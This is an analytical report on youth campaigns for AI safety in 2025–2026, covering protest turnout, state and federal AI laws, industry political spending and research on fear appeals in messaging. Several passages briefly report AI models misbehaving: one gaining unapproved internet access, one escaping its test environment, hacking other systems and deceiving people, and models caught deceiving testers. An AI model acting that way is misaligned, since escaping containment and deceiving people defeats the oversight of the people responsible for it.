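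Turnout grew quickly from almost nothing. The November crowd was more than three times the size of February's, and it gathered over two months after Coxon's post, so some of the September surge lasted. But if "tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000 people, all living in Britain, the marchers equalled at most 5% of that number. Marching takes more effort than signing up online, so an official would probably give more weight to 1,000 marchers than to 20,000 sign-ups. Eight days before the November march, a German climate movement well past its peak brought out 3,000 people in Hamburg alone.

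There is no national count of participants in the American walkout of 20 October. KQED reported rallies in 50 cities and campuses, and about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, some with signs about water and data centres. News 12 Westchester reported dozens at SUNY Purchase.

If the 50 sites averaged as few people as San Francisco, about 1,200 people took part in total, or 5,000 if they averaged 100. One or two big rallies, for example in Boston or New York, could make the true number higher, and any proper count would be more reliable than these rough estimates. Turnout in San Francisco may have been low partly because the event was at an office on the edge of the city on a working Tuesday. Still, the available reports fit a total turnout in the low thousands much better than one in the tens of thousands.

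### Why concern does not fill the streets

The low priority young people give AI explains only part of the low turnout, because nearly everyone who considers AI the country's biggest threat must also have stayed away. If 4% of the roughly 50 million Americans aged 18 to 29 held that view, that would be two million people. This estimate is generous because the poll covered only students and recent graduates, but even 500,000 people would be 100 times the higher estimate of turnout at the walkout.

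Two leaders of Harvard's Institute of Politics, which runs the Youth Poll, suggest that distrust keeps young Americans from organizing more. In Boles (2026), *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, an interviewer asked them why young Americans were not organizing more when young people across Europe were protesting about the cost of living. Betsy Fischer Martin, the institute's director, replied that this generation had grown up with polarization, conflict and distrust of institutions, and had known nothing else. John Della Volpe, its director of polling, wondered whether people in other countries have more faith that their institutions will respond. In the institute's own data, only 34% of young Americans trusted that the midterm elections would be fair and accurate.

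Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, however, because students on far more campuses had joined the walkout against sexual violence twelve days earlier, and they had no more reason to trust institutions. Many students know someone who has suffered sexual violence, and the people they want action from are often administrators on their own campus. Most have never met anyone harmed by an AI training run, and the companies and legislators who could stop one are usually far away.

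Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets", 2026) covers a PauseAI rally in Berlin that September, one of the first of its kind in Germany. Fear of a superior machine was long a niche concern, according to the report. One of the activists, 30-year-old Benjamin Schmidt, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. Schmidt had already thought about superintelligence as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, but did nothing. Schmidt believed then that it was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it.

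Those are probably still the most common reasons for staying at home. The first has weakened as models have improved, and a new AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins changed Schmidt's mind. The September warnings weakened the second, because the people building the systems admitted that they might lose control. More frightening news does not solve the third, the free-rider problem, in which each person leaves a shared task to others. The economist Mancur Olson described it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

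A personal invitation might get more worried people to turn out, if McAdam's findings on Freedom Summer hold for AI. A movement with a few thousand active members can personally invite only a few people, so millions of worried people have probably never been invited by someone they know. If so, turnout could grow quickly once each campus has a small group, even if opinion hardly changes.

### What later counts would show

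The first good test will be in London. If PauseAI UK marches again in the spring of 2027 without a fresh alarm in the news, a crowd well above 1,000 would suggest that the September recruits have stayed and are bringing others. A return to about 300 would fit Downs's attention cycle. The comparison will mean little unless someone independent counts the marchers. A survey like Fisher's in Washington could also show how many of them are under 30 and how many have come before.

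In the United States, the number of protest sites is a poor measure of mobilization, because an organizer can add a site by finding one willing student. Better measures would be the number of people per site and the number of campuses that hold a second protest under different leaders after the seniors graduate in May. Only PauseAI and Irreplaceable have figures on how many of the people who sign up ever attend an event, and they could publish them.

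Pew's question on concern is the easiest for journalists to quote but the least useful for forecasting turnout, since 55% of young adults were concerned and the walkout was still small. Generation Lab's question about the biggest threat would be more useful if the firm repeated it with the same wording. The firm has no earlier figure for AI to compare with October's, so nobody can tell whether the 4% who named AI was a rise. An increase to 10% in 2027 would matter more to a campaign than another ten points of general concern, particularly if those respondents named superintelligence and not only jobs.

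## What has moved AI law so far

Before students walked out in October 2026, three American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI. Sneha Revanur's group, Encode, worked on all three, using lawyers and lobbyists rather than mass protests. The laws require companies to disclose how they manage risks but don't limit which models they can train. Bereaved parents, concern about electricity bills and alarm inside AI companies had more influence on most other AI measures than young campaigners did.

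### Encode loses a bill and wins a weaker one

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied only to the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

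In California, an organization can formally sponsor a bill, which lets its staff join negotiations over the text. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047. Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the group had recruited unions and Hollywood actors to support the bill.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put both into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the law the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

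SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and some limits on releasing models. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly also lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Revanur is proudest that Encode's negotiators kept the law's coverage of models that companies use only internally, which may be more capable than anything they sell. But according to the same analysis, companies don't have to publish their risk assessments of those models and instead send the state confidential summaries.

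Few youth-founded groups have evidence as good as Encode's that they influenced a law. The committee analysis names Encode as one of three sponsors. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), published by Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, lists Encode among the leaders of a multi-year campaign.

Revanur does not call the bill's passage a victory against the odds. Earlier work by Newsom's experts had made it easier to pass, new models had made legislators nervous, and Anthropic supported it. But Newsom might never have appointed the experts if the legislature had not first sent him SB 1047. Without Encode, California would probably still have passed some AI safety law by 2026, but that law might well have left out models that companies don't release.

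It is less clear that this was a victory for young people as a group. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Encode's members acquired the derogatory nickname "backpack kids", so people in Sacramento noticed their age. But by 2026 the group had stopped relying on student volunteers, and its website listed a team of ten, including a general counsel and several policy advisers.

### New York and Illinois follow

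On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), who sponsored a similar bill in New York, argued in their statement *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* that the new law proved such rules could work. Governor Kathy Hochul signed their bill, the RAISE Act, that December. It requires developers to explain their safety measures and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

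Encode says on its website that it helped pass the RAISE Act. Its work in California makes this likely, but the main evidence is Encode's own account.

Illinois went further in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes a law that requires annual independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Asked whether a weak law in California would set a low standard for everyone else, Revanur could point to Illinois, where legislators had just approved the audits that California gave up. Revanur thinks governors find it easier to sign such a bill once another governor has done so and received credit for it.

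A company with a poor safety plan can pass the Illinois audit. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company is following its own plan. The penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, a first violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

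All three state laws are closer to AI development policy than a rule on chatbots in schools, because they apply to the companies that build the models and to risks that can arise before release. But none of them requires permission to train a model or stops a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, and would have been much less likely to support it if it had done either.

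### Keeping Congress from cancelling the state laws

State AI laws are useful to campaigners only if Congress does not override them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and others tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode ran a coalition of more than 200 organizations against the ban, according to AI News' *California's new AI safety law* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

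One group's lobbying could not have won 99 votes in the Senate. Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own laws, country singers in Nashville wanted protection from AI copies of their voices, and child safety groups feared losing rules on chatbots. Revanur makes the narrower and more believable claim that these people would not all have found one another unless somebody had organized the calls. By the time of the interview, Encode was helping to fight such a ban for the third time.

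Revanur also observed that people with very different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a shared policy. A pause campaign can therefore learn only so much from the victory. A conservative who wants Tennessee to protect singers and a researcher who fears extinction could both oppose the ban, but they would have to agree on far more to write a law that stops AI training.

After the Senate refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* argues that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from South Dakota to California. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the laws in California and New York are still on the books.

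### Parents, and a few teenagers, get rules on products

Rules to protect children from chatbots have moved faster than rules on AI development, largely because parents could describe what had happened to their children. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine lost their 16-year-old son, Adam, the following year and sued OpenAI. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the US Senate in September 2025.

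The next month Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind any user they know is a minor that the chatbot is a machine. Families can sue a company that breaks the law. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. Companies can comply with SB 243 by changing how they run a finished product, without changing how they train the next one.

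Children appeared in this campaign mostly as victims, as they had in the debate over nuclear war. But teenagers spoke for themselves in the campaign for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a May 2025 federal law that bans sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into nudes. She and her mother took the case to Cruz, who introduced the bill, and Berry then campaigned for it in Washington. Encode also lists this law among its wins.

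Berry is the closest equivalent AI politics has had to the Parkland survivors. She had suffered an obvious harm, and legislators of both parties could fix part of it without offending anyone whose support they needed. But Cruz, her most important ally, then championed the ban on state AI laws. Politicians who are willing to protect teenagers from one abuse of AI may still oppose any rule on how companies build it.

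### Electricity bills stop more buildings than fear does

The most widespread limits on the AI industry are local. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Tom's Hardware attributes the backlash against data centres largely to fear of higher utility bills and noise (*Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*), so many of those voters were probably not thinking about AI itself.

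State politicians had already learned to use the issue. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's 2025 governor's race by linking high electricity bills to data centres that did not "pay their fair share". Hochul later promised to make them pay more tax in New York. Both promises would raise the cost of data centres but still allow companies to build them.

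Local bans are binding and quick to pass, but a company that one county turns away can try the next. Young people's part in these votes was probably small. Climate groups with young members have joined some of the campaigns, but a ballot measure needs a majority of local voters to pass, and most American voters are well over 30.

The national moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed would be harder to get around, but Congress has not passed it.

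### A superintelligence ban with two sponsors

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, and they released the details on 23 September. After the pause that accompanies the ban, companies would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

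The penalties are far heavier than those in state laws. A person who breaks the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people in tests, so the clause, read strictly, could ban products that millions of people use. Opponents would point that out in a hearing.

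Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that current AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Yet the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that worries about the same risks, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. If the bill cannot win over every safety group, it will have trouble winning over senators who are only mildly worried.

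Young protesters cannot have done much to bring about the bill, which Sanders and Casar announced five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and almost seven weeks before the student walkout. Other politicians also acted before the walkout. On 18 September Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and four days later Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Fortune connects these announcements to the 2028 presidential race. The walkout may help keep the candidates' attention on AI.

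In September the bill had no number and, with Republicans in control of Congress, very little chance of passing. Democrats won both chambers in November. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda, Tom's Hardware reported.

Ansari's demand would still need much more support to become law. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto whatever passes before his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The new Congress is much more likely to hold hearings on a pause than to enact one.

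### What the midterms showed about money

Industry money is the usual explanation for weak AI laws, and that explanation had an unusually public test in 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. It wants a single federal law that would override state laws. Anthropic backed a rival group that supports regulation.

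Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost in June, though the RAISE Act remained law, and he said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other politicians may have learned that regulating AI can bring $10 million or more of advertising into their next race.

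After that the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

Most of the Republicans backed by Leading the Future and its allies were defeated, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits opposition to data centres for Democratic victories.

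A candidate backed by the AI industry could easily have lost for reasons other than that backing, since Republicans did badly across the country. The record of groups hostile to the industry needs the same caution. Gage counts 11 candidates whom two such groups opposed, all of whom lost, but a group can choose to oppose candidates who are already in trouble. The industry also faced more than public anger. By Gage's figures, super PACs that favour safety rules or oppose the industry outspent the other side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

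In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A week earlier, 4% of students and recent graduates had named AI as the country's biggest threat. These results look very different, but the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and voters can call something a major factor without ranking it above the cost of living. For many voters, a nearby data centre probably was a cost-of-living issue. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voters want cheaper electricity and stricter companies, but still not know what they think about training runs.

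### Why the companies slowed down

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In its account, OpenAI attributes the second pause to that incident and does not mention protest.

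The timing is also evidence against protest as the main cause. The August pause came before Coxon's resignation and the surge of recruits to PauseAI, and the September pause came a month before the American walkout. Both pauses were short. They show that stopping for a few days is technically possible, but they weren't regulation, because OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

Calls for a general slowdown had more to do with public alarm. A few days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that said AI development was moving too fast and asked the government to help slow it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Some critics saw these appeals as attempts to win favourable regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force*). Later that month, Altman and Amodei took the request for oversight to the United Nations, according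 to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). In late November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when they can show adequate safeguards.

The critics have a point about self-interest, but it does not make the proposals worthless. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so one that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask the government to restrain every company. An insincere company would make the same request, hoping for mild rules. It is easier to tell the two apart when a specific bill with real penalties reaches a vote.

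Pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's position on audits, which it opposed in California in 2025 and accepted in Illinois a year later. Revanur attributes the change partly to OpenAI's researchers, who had begun to notice and complain about what its lobbyists were doing. Revanur also cites continued pressure from outside groups and a growing sense that attacking moderate politicians such as Bores was a mistake, since angrier ones were waiting to replace them. Revanur has an interest in believing that advocacy works, but gives the most weight to employees. They are expensive to replace, and many could get a job at a competitor within weeks. Student protesters lack this leverage unless OpenAI hopes to hire them.

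### Is AI becoming a party issue?

In September 2026 Trump tried to make it one. On social media he accused "the radical left" of wanting to destroy AI and promised to create an "AI Force" to protect the industry, Yildirim reports. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had just called for "responsible pacing", citing a scientific report that found a slight but real chance of catastrophic harm. Trump replied that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about global warming (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

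Trump's comparison of AI safety to the climate movement could hurt a pause campaign more than the insults. Americans have split by party over climate for decades, and a Republican Congress undid much of the 2022 climate law that Democrats had passed alone. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as another left-wing cause, any law that depends on Democratic votes may last only until the next change of power. A walkout organized by people from the climate movement, with Sunrise among its partners, makes the comparison easier to believe.

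Not all Republicans have followed him so far. In the Illinois House, every Republican who voted on the AI law supported it, and in the state Senate only five Republicans voted against it. Steve Bannon, who once worked in Trump's White House, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September. Conservative family groups belong to Encode's coalition. Leading the Future runs separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that its strategists think they can win support in both parties but can't count on either.

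Republican and Democratic voters had fairly similar views on AI in 2025. Pew found that they were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it. In a Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Both polls came well before Trump's attacks, so they cannot show whether Republicans have since changed their minds.

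A pause seems to be dividing politicians sooner than regulation in general. The Illinois law passed almost without opposition, while the pause and ban come from a senator who calls himself a democratic socialist and from the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Campaigners would learn more about the bill's prospects from one Republican co-sponsor than from ten more on the left.

### How far up the ladder each campaign has climbed

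On the ladder of outcomes, the third rung is the political agenda, the fourth a law, the fifth enforcement and the sixth survival.

| Measure | What it restricts | Young campaigners' part | Rung by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Development | Encode co-sponsored it | Third: passed, then vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Requires disclosure from developers; no limit on training | Encode co-sponsored it and negotiated the text | Fourth: in force since January 2026 |
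| New York RAISE Act | Requires disclosure from developers; no limit on training | Encode says it helped | Fourth: takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires disclosure and yearly audits; no limit on training | Encode says it helped | Fourth: takes effect in January 2028 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Use | Teenage victims campaigned for it | Fourth at least |
| California SB 243 | Use | Small; parents led | Fourth at least |
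| Local data centre measures | Where companies can build | Probably small | Fourth, place by place |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development | None that shows before its announcement | Third |

SB 53 has survived attempts in Washington to override it, which is part of what the sixth rung requires. It is harder to tell whether the law has reached the fifth, because a disclosure law can look successful as long as companies file the right documents. Revanur worries that the state offices that enforce it will lack experts and money, and Encode now works on that problem too. A student group would have trouble doing the same, since the work involves following budgets and appointments for years after the law is signed.

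Every measure that would directly stop a company from training a more capable model is still on the third rung. The youth-founded group with the best record has so far worked mainly for laws that at least one leading AI company could accept. Nobody has tested whether a large youth movement could pass a law that all the leading AI companies oppose.

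## Does fear bring people in and keep them?

Irreplaceable's published plan is to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and turn those feelings into a movement that can win federal legislation. The plan mentions anxiety once and anger five times. In it, Irreplaceable promises that members of Congress who side with the AI companies will face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". Other campaigners rely more on fear. In April 2026, AI safety groups were signing up content creators to spread warnings about AI online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

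A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have tested fear appeals for more than sixty years, mostly to get people to stop smoking, use condoms or drive more carefully. In these tests, fear usually persuades people a little. The tests provide much less evidence about whether frightened people will join a political campaign, or still belong to it a year later.

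### A threat needs a remedy

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed a model of why some warnings work and others fail. Someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. Otherwise, they become frightened and consider whether they can do anything about it. Their answer depends on their efficacy beliefs, meaning whether they think they can take an action and that it would make a difference.

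People with strong efficacy beliefs try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine or fitting a smoke alarm. Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people with weak efficacy beliefs try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid the subject or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them. ORAU's short guide to the model, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, warns that a frightening message with no remedy can therefore backfire.

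A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else gets one. A student who fears superintelligence can easily walk out of class, but the walkout reduces the danger only if thousands of others join, Congress responds, the companies obey and other countries act similarly. By Witte's reasoning, this is close to the worst case for a fear appeal, because the threat is enormous and the remedy looks weak. A campaign could offer a smaller step with a visible result, such as getting one legislator to support a bill.

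Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK presents a remedy along with the threat. "If we do pause, then we can get things under control," he told Foot, and he argued that a pause would be easier on the public than climate action because nobody would have to use less energy. This addresses doubts about whether a pause would work, but a listener still has to believe that joining PauseAI would help bring one about.

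### What the experiments on fear found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

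Messages that also told people they could act, or that acting would help, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did not. This supports half of Witte's model. The other half has less support, because even messages without this reassurance had a positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages were no more effective than moderately frightening ones.

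*Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is closer to Witte's original view. It included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Only six studies qualified, so neither analysis settles whether a warning without a remedy is useless or merely weak, but campaigners have reason to include a remedy in either case.

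These studies are only indirect evidence about joining a march. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health and only 13 the environment or society. The participants were close to the right age for a youth movement, averaging just under 23. Many studies measured only what people said they thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

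### Worry, anger and hope among climate activists

Research on climate activism is more relevant because it deals with young people, a global threat and collective action. But most of it comes from surveys that measure feelings and activism at the same time. Worry may have led people to protest, but activists also hear a lot of bad climate news, which could have made them more worried.

Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando (2022) followed about 2,200 Australian adolescents from the age of 10 or 11 to 18 or 19, tracking their worry about climate change. Those whose worry stayed high or grew were more engaged with news and politics at the end than those whose worry stayed moderate. This makes it somewhat more likely that worry came first, although politically minded parents could have caused both. Following politics also takes much less effort than campaigning.

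Worry that keeps someone awake may work differently. Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia (2020) developed a climate anxiety scale that measures how much thoughts about climate change interfere with people's sleep, concentration or work. Higher scores were correlated with other negative emotions but not with more action on climate change. In other surveys, distress was correlated with more activism, perhaps because milder feelings were counted as distress. Even if some worry helps a campaign recruit people, organizers cannot assume that a lot of worry would help more.

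Anger has a clearer link to protest than fear or hope does. In a survey of just over 2,000 Norwegian adults, 48% said they felt angry about climate change, most often about what people were doing or failing to do. Green Queen's *The Most Powerful Emotion Driving Climate Change Activism is Anger* reports that anger's link with activism was seven times as strong as hope's. In *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement?*, Lubag (2024) reports that angry people also supported climate policies but did not necessarily change their own habits. Anger therefore suits a campaign for a law, which needs political pressure more than changes in personal habits. But the Norwegian survey measured anger and activism at the same time, and activists may be angry partly because they have spent years being ignored.

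There is better evidence that a sense of injustice causes people to act. Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) combined 182 results on collective action, some of them from experiments. People were more likely to act when they saw an injustice, believed their group could correct it and identified with that group. Feeling the injustice, for example as anger, had a stronger effect than just judging that it existed. Someone can be terrified of superintelligence without blaming anyone for it, identifying with a group or believing that a group could stop it.

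Hope can encourage or discourage action, depending on its source. Maria Ojala (2012) found that Swedish teenagers did more for the environment if their hope came from trusting people to tackle climate change, and less if it came from playing the problem down.

### Warnings about AI do change minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a talk of about 13 minutes, which was followed by a longer conversation. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 70%. People who go to such an event are not typical, and they had just heard the case for being afraid.

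In a larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments in the United States and Britain. Stories about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. This counters the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from those harms.

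Who gives the warning also seems to matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

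The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. The result does fit Birkland's work on focusing events. Engagious also found that people supported all six safety policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included audits, export controls and incident reports, but not a pause.

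### Signatures are harder to get than agreement

*How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. Nadel directs Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, and was seeking money to find out which messages might close it.

Making people more afraid of AI may not bring them into a movement. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants randomly assigned to read a fictional politician's gloomy statement about AI, automation and jobs were 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene, but the statement had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. An optimistic statement reduced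 that willingness by about three points, and a balanced one had a similar effect.

Even people who said they would act rarely did. Across the whole survey, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed when they got the link, about one in 14 of those who had said yes. The statements were about jobs, so a warning about extinction might have had a different effect.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a message by how many minds it changes. In experiments with 14,779 people, AI chatbots tried to change participants' attitudes or get them to sign real petitions and donate to charity. The chatbots succeeded at both, but there was no sign that success at one went with success at the other. All eight strategies aimed at behaviour produced more action than the best strategy for changing attitudes.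 Human campaigners may get different results, but the findings suggest that they should ask people for a specific action and count how many take it.

Few tests of AI messages have done this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last of the six themes overall, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method ranks messages against one another, people could still find the last-ranked message compelling. The study didn't ask participants to take any action, and the researchers work for organizations with an interest in how the public hears about AI.

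Their focus groups also revealed a problem with the winning theme. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, because they thought retraining was up to them.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction do badly partly because people push away reminders of their own death. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three predictions based on this idea and confirmed none of them. Messages that mentioned death did have a smaller same-day effect than those that did not (0.16 against 0.34), but the margins of error overlap slightly. Trippenbach and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover, and the focus groups that heard about the escaped OpenAI model support it.

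Social Change Lab ran its trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

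This is the most relevant experiment so far, but the post leaves out how many people signed after reading about each harm. It gives an index with the top harm set at 100, which ranks the messages but doesn't show how many signatures each one produced. The post also misdescribes one of the psychological barriers in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper, so its account of the trial may contain mistakes too. The post says anger was the only emotion that predicted action. However, the researchers could assign people to read about a harm but not to feel angry, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier.

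If the trial is right, a campaign might do better to ask worried people to act than to make more people worried. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that Britons who favour regulating AI are already more likely to vote and be politically active than those who do not.

### The case for telling people the worst

Most campaigners who talk about extinction do so because they believe the danger is real. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is even roughly right to put the chance above 10%, fear is a reasonable response, and a campaign that hid the danger to recruit more people would be misleading them. Message tests only measure how people react to hearing about the danger, not whether it is real.

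Campaigners can also point to PauseAI's surge in sign-ups after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. The surge is compatible with the trial's result, because experiments measure the average response, while a new movement can grow quickly by reaching very unusual people. If 20,000 people joined and all were adults living in Britain, they would be about one in 2,750 British adults, and a trial with 3,467 participants would include only one or two of them. A message could have little effect on nearly everyone and still be the best way to find a few thousand dedicated volunteers.

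The events of September don't show the effect of fear alone, though. Coxon was an insider who blamed two named companies, which gave people someone to be angry with, and AI agents were already in the news for hacking. A volunteer handing out leaflets about extinction in an ordinary week has none of these advantages.

A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, apparently a PauseAI organizer, estimates that about half of those who join the group are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The commenter sees a real risk that PauseAI will become a general anti-AI group, and tries to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a group known for warning about extinction does not recruit through fear of extinction alone.

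Campaigners also argue that taking action gives frightened people back a sense of control. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and young adults and found that climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression, but less strongly among those who took part in collective action. Acting alone, for example by recycling, made no such difference. This fits the campaigners' claim and suggests that being with others is part of the benefit. But the survey questioned people only once, and those who are less depressed probably find it easier to go to meetings. A trial that randomly invited some anxious people to join a local group would provide much better evidence.

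### Fear is better for one march than for a year of meetings

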